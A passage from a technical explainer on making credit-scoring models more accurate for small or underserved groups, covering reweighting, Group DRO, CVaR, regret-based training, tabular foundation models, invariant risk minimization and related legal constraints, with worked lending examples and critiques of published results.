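With ε = 0.05 and no change in overall accuracy, the group's accuracy can change by at most 10 points. The bound doesn't imply that well-separated groups will be sensitive to their share of the data, so the researchers tested this. When they retrained whole models, the correlation between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the dataset and training method. For two large radiology models, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. As the separations predicted, balancing the radiology data by view or type of scanner raised average group accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by gender or race did little.

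Separation is therefore a useful guide to which groups to check first, but not a guarantee. The researchers estimated separation for one dimension of the representation at a time and averaged the results, which can give a smaller value than the distance in the theorem. Estimates for small groups also tend to be too high. In the skin data, even random groups looked separate enough to make the bound nearly useless.

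These experiments also replaced one group's cases with another's instead of adding cases. If a group's share of the data makes no difference, a case from another group helps it about as much as one of its own. Adding cases from either group might still help.

### How far to correct the shares

Suppose the lender is about to enter a market where 30% of applicants have short histories. The standard correction is to raise the short-history loans' share of the training weight from 5% to 30%. This would be right with unlimited data, provided that each group is alike in both markets, but with limited data it makes the model depend heavily on the 500 short-history loans.

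Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, treat this as a trade-off between bias and variance. If the small group gets a share λ of the total weight, they bound the extra loss in the new population by

C_bias (λ − π_target)² + C_var (λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of cases in the small and large groups, and π is the small group's share. The first term is the cost of training for the wrong mixture, and the second is the cost of relying on few cases. For the lender, the expression in the second bracket is as large at λ = 30% as it would be with only 4,300 equally weighted loans. At 50% the equivalent is 1,900 loans. The bound is lowest at

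λ* = (1 − γ) π_target + γ π_train,

where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.2, the lender should give short histories 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25% of the weight. γ is larger when the small group has few cases or when much the same model suits both groups, and it approaches zero as the data grow. Since it depends on unknown constants, Asiaee and Aryan recommend trying several values and choosing the one with the lowest loss on held-out data, weighted to match the target population.

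The proof of the bound omits a term that is zero only when λ equals the target share, so the exact formula is unproven. A simulation with 2,000 cases still showed the trade-off. The small group's share was 10% in training and 50% in the target population, and the best weight was about 30%. The log loss was 0.542 with that weight, 0.556 with full correction and 0.551 with no correction.

Full correction did worst when the small group was tiny. Asiaee and Aryan trained models to predict high incomes from census data in which 1% of the people were women, then tested them on equal numbers of women and men:

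| Training cases | No correction | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 81.5% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| 500 | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 81.8% | 82.4% |

With 200 cases, full correction gave half the total weight to two women. But partial correction was hardly better than ordinary training, so the main lesson is to avoid extreme weights. Partial correction helped more on a reoffending dataset in which the small group made up 10% of the training data, raising accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8%.

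Asiaee and Aryan also argue that developers should correct the shares before they measure how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy. A constraint may happen to give an underrepresented group more influence. If the developer compares the constrained model with an uncorrected one, the constraint will seem to improve accuracy, even though changing the weights would have improved it as much or more. In one of their experiments, a model constrained to satisfy demographic parity was 76.2% accurate, compared with 74.8% for ordinary training and 77.5% for the corrected model. The constrained model was therefore 1.4 points more accurate than the ordinary model but 1.3 points less accurate than the corrected one.

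The argument is sound, but those figures are hard to reconcile with the table above. The experiment used 1,000 people from the same census data, 5% of them women, and ordinary training should not have performed so much worse with 5% women than with 1%. In a larger test, demographic parity lowered accuracy by 4.6 points after correction. As Asiaee and Aryan say, such a loss alone is not a reason to reject the constraint, since people may want equal treatment for other reasons.

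### Which groups to sample next

A lender with money for new data has to decide whom to collect it from. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, show that moving towards equal numbers in every combination of group and outcome isn't always the quickest way to improve the model.

The method assumes that the model's features are normally distributed, with one set of features for the outcome and another for the group. It uses a trained model's accuracy on each of the four combinations of outcome and group to estimate how easily the first set distinguishes the outcomes and the second distinguishes the groups. These estimates are used to calculate how changing the training mix would affect the average accuracy across the four combinations. Data is then added to shift the mix in the direction that raises that average fastest.

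In their model, if half the cases are positive and group is unrelated to outcome, the best classifier is the same whatever the groups' sizes. A mix of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5% is then as good as four equal shares, at least with unlimited data. Joint balancing helps in this case because it makes group independent of outcome, which doesn't require the small group to grow.

Pan and colleagues compared their method with moving towards equal shares on three image datasets and one of online comments, using three starting mixes for each. After 15 steps, their method had higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 points (6.5 on average). In one comparison on celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 80.2% with their method and 69.3% with the other. These gains are probably larger than a typical developer would see, because they chose starting mixes for which the two methods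 gave very different advice. They ran each comparison only three times, and the difference in average group accuracy was statistically significant at the 5% level in seven of the 12. None of the datasets came from credit or medicine.

They also used the calculated mix as a target for resampling existing data. One dataset of bird photographs had 6,404 images in its largest group and 28 in its smallest. Repeating images until all four groups had 6,404 used each of the 28 about 229 times, and worst-group accuracy fell from 37.6% to 36.6%. The calculated mix used each about 31 times, and worst-group accuracy rose to 54.1%. The results for dropping images are unreliable because the paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% and an average of 77.7% for ordinary balancing, and the average can't be below the lowest group's accuracy.

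A more direct method is to add 10% more data from each group in turn, retrain, and see which addition helps most. In a comparison on the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 79.4% with this method and 84.2% with Pan and colleagues' method. It needs five training runs each time, but that takes little compute for a typical credit model, and it doesn't assume normal distributions.

### Choosing between weights, cases and features

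A lender should try reweighting first, because it takes only computing time. The lender can train models with several weights between the group's present share and its expected share, then compare them on held-out borrowers. If the group's error falls by more than chance would explain, and the expected loss across all applicants also falls, the lender should use the best of these weights. Reweighting can't help a group the lender has never funded, because it has no cases to weight.

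If reweighting the existing data doesn't help enough, but the model's error on the group is still falling as it trains on more data, the lender should collect data on more loans. These should be loans to the group itself if the model represents its members differently from other borrowers with the same outcome. Otherwise, data on loans to other people may help about as much, and the lender can collect whichever is cheapest. If the lender has never funded the group, it needs to approve some of the group's applicants at random.

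If the curve is flat and a model trained only on the group does no better, as with Blattner and Nelson's minority applicants, the lender needs new features, such as bank-account records. It can test these on past borrowers who agree to share them, and buy them for everyone only if they help distinguish group members who repay from those who default.

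## Training for the worst-off group

Reweighting leaves the developer to guess how much each group should count. Group DRO sets the weights during training by repeatedly giving more weight to the groups with higher losses. If θ stands for the model's parameters, it looks for

min_θ max_g R_g(θ),

the model with the lowest worst-group risk. As shown earlier, the highest group risk equals the highest weighted average of the group risks, so the problem is the same as

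min_θ max_q Σ q_g R_g(θ),

where the weights q_g sum to 1 and none is negative. This version is easier to solve because weights can change gradually, whereas the identity of the worst group can jump at every step. The algorithm alternates between the weights and the model:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Compute the model's average loss L_g in each group.
3. Multiply each weight by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and divide by the total so that the weights again sum to 1.
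4. Change the model's parameters slightly to reduce Σ q_g L_g.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data.

Suppose the lender's model has an average log loss of 0.2 for long credit histories and 0.4 for short ones, and η is 1. The starting weights of 0.5 become 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.611 and 0.5 × e^0.4 = 0.746. Dividing each by their total gives new weights of 45% and 55%. The 500 short-history loans now have more influence on the next step than the 9,500 others, and each counts 23 times as much as a long-history loan. If the losses never changed, the weight on short histories would reach 88% after ten updates.

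In practice the losses change, and the weights usually either settle where the two groups' losses are equal or go almost entirely to applicants with short histories, because their loss stays higher under any model. For simple models such as logistic regression, the result is also the best model for some fixed set of weights. In that case, group DRO automatically reweights the groups for the least favourable mix of applicants instead of the mix the lender expects.

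The algorithm needs a group label for every training case, and *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this labelling as costly or infeasible for large datasets. Once trained, the model can be used without an applicant's group label.

### Why large networks need regularization

A large neural network can fit nearly every training case perfectly, which leaves Group DRO almost no training loss to reduce in any group. If the average training loss is 0.001 and borrowers with short histories make up 5% of the data, their average training loss is at most 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02. The loss on new applicants with short histories may still be high, because the network can memorize the few such borrowers in the training data while learning its general rule from everyone else.

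Sagawa and colleagues found that plain Group DRO failed for this reason. They fixed it by stopping training early or by adding an unusually strong penalty on the size of the network's parameters. Either change limits memorization, so the groups' training losses stay above zero and the group weights affect training again. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, and average accuracy stayed high. A developer who tunes the penalty for average accuracy alone could easily miss this gain, since large networks often do well on average without a strong penalty.

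Sagawa and colleagues also add C/√n_g to each group's loss before updating the weights, where n_g is the number of cases in the group. The addition is larger for small groups because their training loss tends to understate future loss by more. Kim and colleagues set C to 5. For the lender, this would add 0.22 to the loss for short histories and 0.05 to the loss for long ones, and the first update would give short histories 59% of the weight instead of 55%.

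### When the worst-off group is the noisiest

Group DRO compares the groups' losses without accounting for how far each could fall. If one group's outcomes are harder to predict from the available inputs, that group can keep nearly all the weight even after the model's predictions for it are as good as they can get.

In the earlier example with identical credit files, everyone in the first group repays and half of the second group does. The lowest possible log loss is therefore zero in the first group and 0.69 in the second. A regret-based method subtracts this lowest possible loss, R*_g, and looks for

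min_θ max_g [R_g(θ) − R*_g].

Agarwal and Zhang analysed this approach in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022). In the example, the three ways of training give different answers:

| Training method | Predicted chance of repayment | Loss, first group | Loss, second group | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75% | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
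| Group DRO | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Regret-based training | 80% | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

Group DRO produces a prediction that is exactly right for the second group and badly wrong for the first. The regret-based method avoids this, but it leaves the second group worse off than ordinary training does. Someone who wants to prioritize the worst-off group may therefore reject the regret-based method.

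The correction also depends on an estimate of R*_g, which a developer would normally get by training a separate model on each group. A model trained on only 500 short-history loans might be poor. The lender would then overestimate the group's lowest possible loss and underestimate its regret.

Regret also excludes any loss caused by missing information, since R*_g is the best result possible with the available inputs. Blattner and Nelson's separate models for minority applicants did no better than the shared one, so those applicants' regret was close to zero. A regret-based method would have left the accuracy gap in that study's data nearly unchanged.

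### Training without group labels

A lender that doesn't know its borrowers' groups can still train for groups above a certain size. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss over the fraction α of cases with the highest losses. For N cases with losses ℓ_i, Gardner and colleagues write it as

CVaR_α = max_q Σ q_i ℓ_i, with every q_i ≤ 1/(αN),

where the weights now belong to individual cases and again sum to 1. A group with share p has pN members, and its average loss gives each of them a weight of 1/(pN). If p is at least α, this weight is within the limit. CVaR is therefore at least as high as the average loss of every group with a share of α or more, even a group nobody has thought of.

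Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) used a close relative of CVaR as a fairness method in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They were concerned about people who stop using a service because it works badly for them. Their group then makes up less of the next training set, and ordinary training serves it even worse. To prevent this, Hashimoto and colleagues minimized the highest average loss over all distributions within a certain chi-squared distance of the training data, and chose the distance to cover groups above a minimum share. Their fairness method was thus already distributionally robust optimization. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, who tested a version of it, the quantity to minimize is

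√(2ρ + 1) × √E[(ℓ − τ)₊²] + τ, with ρ = (1/α − 1)².

Here (ℓ − τ)₊ is the amount by which a case's loss exceeds a threshold τ, or zero if it doesn't. The threshold is fitted along with the model. Only cases above it affect the model's parameters, and because the excess is squared, the cases with the highest losses count most.

A method that covers every possible group also covers groups made up entirely of the model's mistakes. The lender's model is wrong about 7.35% of loans, so the worst 5% of cases are all mistakes, and CVaR at 5% with the simple loss is 100%. This is a valid upper limit on the error for short histories, but it is too loose to be useful because the actual error is 14%.

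CVaR can also make good probabilities worse. Take the earlier 100 applicants with identical files, 20 of whom will default. With α at 20%, the cases with the highest log loss are the 20 defaulters. Training therefore raises everyone's predicted risk from the correct 20% to 50%, where defaulters and repayers have the same loss. The lender would then overestimate these applicants' risk by a factor of two and a half. Without group labels, the method can't distinguish this irreducible noise from poor predictions for a particular group.

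Kim and colleagues' results suggest this is also a problem in practice. Averaged over five datasets, worst-group accuracy was 47.3% with ordinary training (α = 1) and 37.1% with α = 0.1. None of the stricter settings they tried did better than ordinary training.

Other methods try to guess the groups. One trains a model, then trains another with extra weight on the cases the first got wrong. Another clusters cases that a model represents in similar ways and applies Group DRO to the clusters. Wang and colleagues infer groups for invariant learning, which the next section covers. Among methods with the same access to group labels, theirs raised average worst-group accuracy from 83.9% to 87.0%. But all these methods used a validation set with group labels. A lender with no labels can train for inferred groups, but it can't check how well the model works for the real groups.

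### What the law lets lenders collect and use

Lenders often lack these labels because the law restricts collecting them. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is mortgages, for which lenders must ask about race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination. Lenders may also collect such data to test their own compliance. They must not consider it in any system for judging creditworthiness. This clearly rules out race as a model input, but it is less clear whether a lender may use race only during training, as Group DRO would.

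The rules on age are looser. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as being 62 or older doesn't count against an applicant. Length of credit history isn't a protected characteristic, so the lender in the running example can use it for Group DRO.

In the European Union, data protection law specially restricts the use of data about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. The AI Act of 2024 classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. It allows providers of high-risk systems to process the specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This appears to permit training for the worst-off ethnic group, at least if the provider can show that nothing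 less intrusive would work.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, and extending the permission to other AI systems. The CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B in the same month. A lender should therefore check the text in force before collecting any data.

Keeping an attribute out of a model doesn't make the model fair. Casas, Mues and Yu (2024), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimisation Approach to Fair Credit Scoring*, cite earlier research by Andreeva and Matuszyk in which removing gender from a credit model increased its bias against women.

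### Tree ensembles against robust and fair methods

In 2022, Gardner and colleagues compared 17 types of model in more than 340,000 configurations. They used eight datasets, on topics including income, diabetes, reoffending and credit risk, and divided each into four groups based on two attributes, usually race and sex. The robust methods, including Group DRO and CVaR, trained neural networks. The fairness methods changed the data, the training or the final predictions of tree ensembles. Ordinary tree ensembles such as XGBoost minimized average loss.

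The ordinary tree ensembles did at least as well as the specialized methods. When each type of model was at its highest overall accuracy, no other type had significantly better worst-group accuracy than the trees on any dataset. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly more accurate than Group DRO and the chi-squared method, both overall and for the worst group. It also took much less computing time. On the largest dataset, 12,000 configurations of XGBoost took one day on a CPU, while 3,250 configurations of the chi-squared method took 58 days of GPU time.

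A developer could also make a mistake by choosing a robust model for its low robust risk. Overall and worst-group accuracy were closely correlated (median 0.87), but robust models with equally low CVaR could have very different accuracies. When Gardner and colleagues chose Group DRO and chi-squared models by lowest CVaR instead of highest accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell significantly. The borrowers with a 20% risk and a 50% prediction show how this can happen.

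These results are strong evidence for trying XGBoost first, but they don't show that robust training is pointless. The robust methods used neural networks, which often do worse than trees on tables of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that existing training procedures for trees can't use the robust losses. They also defined groups without using the outcome. If 10% of a group defaults, a model that approves everyone is 90% accurate for that group but misses every defaulter.

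### Robust optimization for credit scores

Casas and colleagues tested a different kind of robust training on five public credit datasets, with younger applicants as the protected group. They used logistic regression, which lenders often prefer because it is easy to interpret. Their method minimizes the worst loss over all datasets within a certain Wasserstein distance of the training data. This distance is the least average change needed to turn one dataset into the other. Changes to a person's inputs count toward the distance, and the developer chooses how much a change to their age group or outcome counts.

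The full version of the method holds the share of each combination of age group and outcome fixed, so unlike Group DRO, it isn't designed for subpopulation shift. It also includes a fairness penalty, which measures the difference between young and older defaulters in the average logarithm of their predicted default probability (the "score gap" below). The "decision gap" combines differences in true-positive and false-positive rates at a chosen cut-off. Each cell gives the result for ordinary logistic regression, then for the robust and fair version.

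| Dataset | AUC | Score gap | Decision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.763 → 0.759 | 0.219 → 0.088 | 0.001 → 0.004 |
| Home Credit | 0.722 → 0.721 | 0.778 → 0.002 | 0.007 → 0.007 |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.701 → 0.700 | 0.197 → 0.001 | 0.006 → 0.003 |
| PAKDD | 0.585 → 0.587 | 0.055 → 0.002 | 0.007 → 0.011 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.642 → 0.710 | 0.338 → under 0.001 | 0.086 → 0.010 |

The score gap almost vanished in four of the five datasets, with little or no loss in AUC. However, much of this improvement may come from how the gap is measured. Robust training shrinks the model's coefficients, which brings everyone's predicted probability closer together. A model that gave every applicant a 20% chance of default would have no score gap at all. Shrinkage hardly affects AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks people. Robust training without the fairness penalty reduced the score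 gap nearly as much, which fits this explanation, and Casas and colleagues warn that the measure favours such models.

The decision gap is closer to what applicants experience, but the results for it are mixed. It fell clearly only for Give Me Some Credit. The measure is also flawed because it adds the two differences before taking the absolute value. If the model flagged 5 percentage points more of the young defaulters and 5 points fewer of the young repayers, the gap would be zero.

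Casas and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet practical, because the computing it needs grows exponentially with the number of cases. They had to cut every dataset to 5,000 cases except German Credit, which has only 1,000. When they changed the mix of applicants in the training data, the robust models' fairness stayed relatively stable, but they didn't find enough evidence that such changes harm robust models significantly less than other models.

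### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on a very large number of tables. A lender can give it a table of past loans and their outcomes, and it predicts the outcome of a new application without further training. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues reported that such models can fail badly on small groups and a small change makes them much more robust.

The experiments began with a simulation in which each case has a yes/no attribute and a yes/no outcome. In the training data, attribute and outcome match 90% of the time, so the two majority groups, where they match, each make up 45% of the cases, and the two minority groups, where they differ, each make up 5%. One input reveals the attribute almost perfectly, and another gives weaker evidence of the outcome. In the test data, all four groups are equally large. The model TabPFN had an average accuracy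 of about 66% over the four groups and about 31% in the worst group.

TabPFN's result is close to what ordinary training should produce, because in the training data the attribute is nine-to-one evidence about the outcome. Even a model that knew the training distribution exactly and minimized its errors there would get only a third of the minority cases right. Noise in the minority cases doesn't explain the result, since a rule that used only the second input would be right about 80% of the time in every group.

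The model's attention weights show how the errors arise. TabPFN compares a new case with the labelled cases in the table and gives each labelled case a weight. The predicted probability of an outcome is the total weight on labelled cases with that outcome. The median weight on cases from the same group was 97% for majority cases and 23% for minority cases, so predictions for minority cases came mostly from other groups.

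Kim and colleagues' method, DR-TFM, changes only these comparisons. The new case is represented by a list of numbers, and a small network multiplies each number by a scaling factor, which changes how strongly the new case matches each past one. If two past cases have matching scores of 2 and 0, for example, they get 88% and 12% of the weight. Scaling that reduces the first score to 1 changes this to 73% and 27%. Training proceeds as follows:

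1. Within each outcome, cluster the cases by how TabPFN represents them, and treat the clusters as groups.
2. Keep 70% of the cases as the table for TabPFN to consult, and use the other 30% to measure each group's loss.
3. Apply Group DRO, changing only the scaling network.

The network has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. In the simulation, training the network raised the median weight on their own group for minority cases from 23% to 56%.

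The researchers then tested the method on five real datasets, including one of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. For each attribute, such as age or sex, they formed four groups by pairing it with the outcome, found the lowest accuracy among the four, and averaged these lowest accuracies over the attributes. The last column gives the average for three US states in a separate test on census incomes.

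| Method | Real group labels in training? | Taiwan credit default | Five datasets | Census incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 30.7% | 46.0% | 66.1% |
| TabPFN | No | 31.1% | 47.9% | 66.8% |
| DR-TFM | No | 60.4% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Group DRO, neural network | Yes | 61.8% | 71.8% | 78.0% |
| Foundation model with a group-balanced table | Yes | 57.7% | 72.0% | 76.1% |
| DR-TFM | Yes | 65.3% | 73.7% | 77.2% |

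Gardner and colleagues didn't separate defaulters from repayers, so XGBoost's weak results here don't contradict their findings. These results show that "worst-group accuracy" can mean very different things depending on how the groups are defined, and that trees lose their advantage when the groups are defined partly by the outcome.

Kim and colleagues also isolated the effect of the training objective, which the 2022 study couldn't do. Worst-group accuracy on the five datasets was 47.3% when they trained the scaling network for average loss and 72.6% when they trained the same network with Group DRO. Retraining the whole of TabPFN gave similar results, 48.0% with average loss and 69.0% with Group DRO. DR-TFM also improved the average results of four other foundation models.

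Inferred groups don't always match the real ones, though. For incomes in Massachusetts, DR-TFM reduced worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9% without real group labels, but raised it to 79.3% with them. A simpler method, giving a foundation model a table with equal numbers of rows from each group, did about as well as Group DRO on the five datasets, without any further training.

The credit result is less impressive for a lender than the worst group's 29-point gain in accuracy suggests, because average accuracy over the four groups rose by only 4.7 points. Defaulters and repayers each make up half of that average, so if accuracy among all defaulters also rose by about 29 points, accuracy among repayers must have fallen by about 20. Roughly 23% of the clients defaulted. In that case, out of every 100 clients, the model would catch about 7 more defaulters and wrongly flag about 15 more repayers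 as defaulters, and its overall accuracy would fall by about 9 points.

That might still be a good trade. If a default costs six times what a good loan earns, as in the textbook illustration, the 7 defaulters matter more than the 15 repayers. But a lender with those costs should already have lowered the cut-off of its ordinary model, which would also catch more defaulters. Kim and colleagues didn't include an ordinary model with a lower cut-off among their 30 comparison methods, so their credit results don't show how much robust training adds beyond that.

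The simulation is better evidence on this point. Both outcomes were equally common in it, and a different cut-off would have helped one minority group and hurt the other. Helping both groups required the model to rely less on the attribute, which meant changing its training or the table it used.

### When to use worst-group training

Worst-group training is most likely to improve on a well-tuned ordinary model when the ordinary model relies on a pattern that holds in the large groups but fails in the small one, and other inputs would predict the small group's outcomes better. If a model trained on the small group alone or on group-balanced data makes fewer mistakes than the ordinary model on new cases from that group, at a comparable cut-off, then Group DRO has room to improve on the ordinary model. Otherwise, reweighting the groups will mostly move errors from one group to another.

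The lender should compare the robust model with a strong ordinary model. For a table of loans, that means a tuned tree ensemble with a cut-off based on the real costs of defaults and lost business. The comparison should cover false-positive and false-negative rates in every group, using real group labels if the law allows. A robust model that catches more defaulters with short histories by refusing many more good payers with short histories makes lending safer, but not clearly fairer to that group.

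Group DRO is worth using if it lowers the worst-off group's error by more than chance would explain and the lender can justify what other applicants lose. Simple reweighting is the better choice when it does as well, because it works with tree ensembles and the noisiest group doesn't determine its weights.

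## Treating groups as domains and learning what they share

Group DRO uses group labels to decide whose errors count most. A developer can also use the labels to decide which inputs a model should rely on. This idea comes from domain generalization, which trains a model on several known domains, such as hospitals, so that it works in a new one. A pattern that predicts disease in only some hospitals may well fail in a new one, so the model should rely on patterns that hold in all the training hospitals.

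In *Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) pointed out that fairness researchers were working on much the same problem, with demographic groups in place of hospitals. They imagine a hospital that serves two populations during the COVID-19 pandemic. At first, most patients from one population have the disease and most from the other don't, so any sign of a patient's population helps predict infection. Later the virus spreads elsewhere and the pattern reverses. A model that relied on such signs could then do worse than chance, and its mistakes would depend on which population a patient came from.

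They set the two fields' training goals side by side. Most of their comparison is below, with a dash where they knew of no matching method:

| Training goal | Needs group or domain labels? | Domain generalization | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average loss in every group | Yes | Risk extrapolation | CVaR fairness |
| Lowest worst-group loss | Yes | Group DRO | – |
| Lowest worst-case loss over reweighted data | No | Distributionally robust optimization | Fairness without demographics |
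| Same outcome rate in every group at a given score | Yes | Invariant risk minimization with a single score | Group sufficiency |
| Same outcome rate in every group for a given representation | Yes | Invariant risk minimization | The same method, with groups as domains |
| The same, with inferred groups | No | Environment inference | Environment inference |
| Accurate probabilities in a large family of groups | No | – | Multicalibration |

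Fairness researchers soon filled the gap beside Group DRO, under the name "minimax fairness".

The main new link was group sufficiency, which requires a given score to correspond to the same outcome rate in every group. This is calibration within groups, except that the score needn't be a probability. For example, if 5% of the people with a score of 600 in each group default, a lender can treat a score of 600 as a 5% risk of default for everybody.

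The lender's yes/no decisions from the first section fail this test. As shown earlier, a refusal is equally reliable in both groups. But among people below the cut-off, 380 of the 8,645 with long histories default (4.4%), compared with 40 of the 410 with short histories (9.8%).

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019 for domain generalization. It trains the model's representation of the inputs, Φ, to satisfy

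E[Y | Φ(X) = h, domain 1] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, domain 2]

for every value h and every pair of domains. If Φ is a single score and the domains are demographic groups, this is group sufficiency. The condition is hard to impose directly because h can take so many values. The practical version, IRMv1, therefore minimizes

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

R_e is the risk in domain e, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and w multiplies every score. If scaling all the scores in some domain slightly up or down would reduce the loss there, the scores aren't the best possible for that domain, and the penalty is positive.

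Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds of default. The lender's model gives every applicant a 20% chance of default, a score of −1.39, but 15% of those with long histories default and 40% of those with short ones. Multiplying the scores by slightly more than 1 would lower the predicted risk and fit the first group better, while multiplying them by slightly less than 1 would raise it and fit the second better. The slopes are 0.05 × 1.39 = 0.07 for the first group and 0.20 × 1.39 = 0.28 for the second, so the penalty is 0.35λ. To reduce it without losing accuracy, the model has to use inputs that explain why people with short histories default more often. IRM allows predictions to differ between the groups, as long as a given prediction is equally reliable in both.

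IRMv1 is a weak test of this. Suppose the model gives half the people in a group a 27% chance of default and the other half a 12% chance, but 17% of each half default. The scores are useless for this group, yet the penalty is zero because the overestimate for one half cancels the underestimate for the other in the slope. The penalty is also zero if the model gives everyone a 50% chance, because that corresponds to a score of zero, which multiplying doesn't change. *FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) cites studies in which IRM failed to find the intended patterns, in some cases even with unlimited data.

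### Removing group information

Domain-adversarial training is an older method from the same field. Ganin and colleagues' domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), published in 2016, has three parts. An encoder f turns the inputs into a representation, a classifier g predicts the outcome from it, and an adversary h tries to predict the domain from it. With groups A as the domains, the objective is

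min over f and g, max over h, of E[loss(g(f(X)), Y)] − λ E[loss(h(f(X)), A)].

The adversary learns to recognise the group, while the encoder learns to help the classifier and to make the adversary's predictions worse. If the adversary does no better than it could without the representation, the representation contains no group information that this adversary can use. The adversary's accuracy alone is a poor guide, because always guessing "long history" would be correct for about 95% of the lender's borrowers.

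If the representation has the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions, and the model satisfies demographic parity. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023) also describes fairness versions in which the adversary receives the outcome as input. The encoder then has to remove only the group differences among people with the same outcome, which leads to equalized odds.

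A lender whose groups have different default rates, here 10% and 20%, can't fully satisfy the conditions behind both IRM and DANN. DANN requires the representation to have the same distribution in both groups, and IRM requires each value of the representation to have the same default rate in both. If both conditions held, the groups' overall default rates would be equal.

### Matching the method to the cause

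The choice between these methods depends on the causal graph. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, cite two earlier papers that proved this for closely related methods. The reasoning is simple if a model uses only the relevant inputs, meaning those whose connection with the outcome is stable:

| How the data arise | Criterion that such a model can satisfy | Method that enforces it |
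|---|---|---|
| The relevant inputs cause the outcome, and differ between groups | Calibration within groups | IRM |
| The outcome causes the relevant inputs, and is more common in some groups | Equalized odds | Adversary that sees the outcome |
| The relevant inputs have the same distribution in every group | Demographic parity | DANN |

In the first case, people with short histories might have more debt, but a given debt is equally risky for everyone. Hiding the difference in debt would make the predictions worse. In the second, pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in young and old patients but is more common in the old. Sick patients then have the same distribution of scores at every age, but a given score implies a higher chance of disease in an old patient.

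Credit is closest to the first case, so IRM suits the lender better than DANN. But IRM assumes that the file contains everything that makes one group riskier than the other. If people with short histories also have less secure jobs, and the file doesn't record this, identical files carry different risks. IRM may then push the model to ignore useful inputs for the sake of a consistency between groups that isn't possible with the data in the file.

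### Inferring groups from an ordinary model's mistakes

IRM needs domain labels, and lenders often have no group labels. Creager and colleagues' solution, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), borrows from fairness methods that search for badly served groups without knowing who belongs to them. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model and freeze it.
2. Give each training case a probability of belonging to domain 1 rather than domain 2, starting at random.
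3. Adjust these probabilities to make the frozen model's IRM penalty as large as possible.
4. Assign each case to a domain at random, using its probability.
5. Train a new model on the two domains with IRM or another method that uses domain labels.

Suppose the lender's ordinary model relies on postcodes. The penalty is large if one domain contains the borrowers whose postcodes correctly predicted whether they repaid, and the other contains those whose postcodes were misleading. A bad postcode goes with default in the first domain and with repayment in the second, so a model that has to treat both domains alike can't use postcodes.

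The first test was to tell low digits from high ones in coloured images. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape predicted the label correctly only about 75% of the time. Colour predicted it correctly 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. For a model that uses only colour, the outcome rate at a given colour differs by just 10 percentage points between the two original domains. If the training images are instead split by whether colour and label agree, the difference is 100 points. This gives IRM a much clearer signal, and EIIL did slightly better with inferred domains than IRM did with the original ones.

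The fair prediction task used US census records. The researchers formed four groups by sex and by whether a person was Black, then resampled the data so that 94% of the men in the training set had high incomes and 6% of the women did. They reversed these figures in the test set. A model that predicted income from sex alone would therefore be right 94% of the time in training and 6% of the time in the test.

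| Method | Digits, training | Digits, test | Census, training | Census, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.3% | 13.8% | 92.7% | 31.1% |
| IRM with the original domains | 71.1% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Adversarial reweighting | – | – | 72.1% | 61.3% |
| EIIL | 73.7% | 68.4% | 69.7% | 78.8% |

Adversarial reweighting is a fairness method in which a second model determines which cases get extra weight. EIIL was much more accurate and brought the four groups' calibration curves closer together, without using group labels in training. However, the researchers chose each method's settings by its results on the test set, which a lender couldn't do, and a complete reversal of men's and women's incomes is an unrealistic shift. The experiment shows that EIIL can stop a model from relying on sex when sex is extremely misleading.

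EIIL also depends on the ordinary model relying on the wrong feature. With fewer than 10% of the digit labels flipped, shape predicted the label more reliably than colour. Ordinary training then worked well, but EIIL failed because it built its domains around a model that was already using the right feature. A lender can't easily tell in advance which situation it is in.

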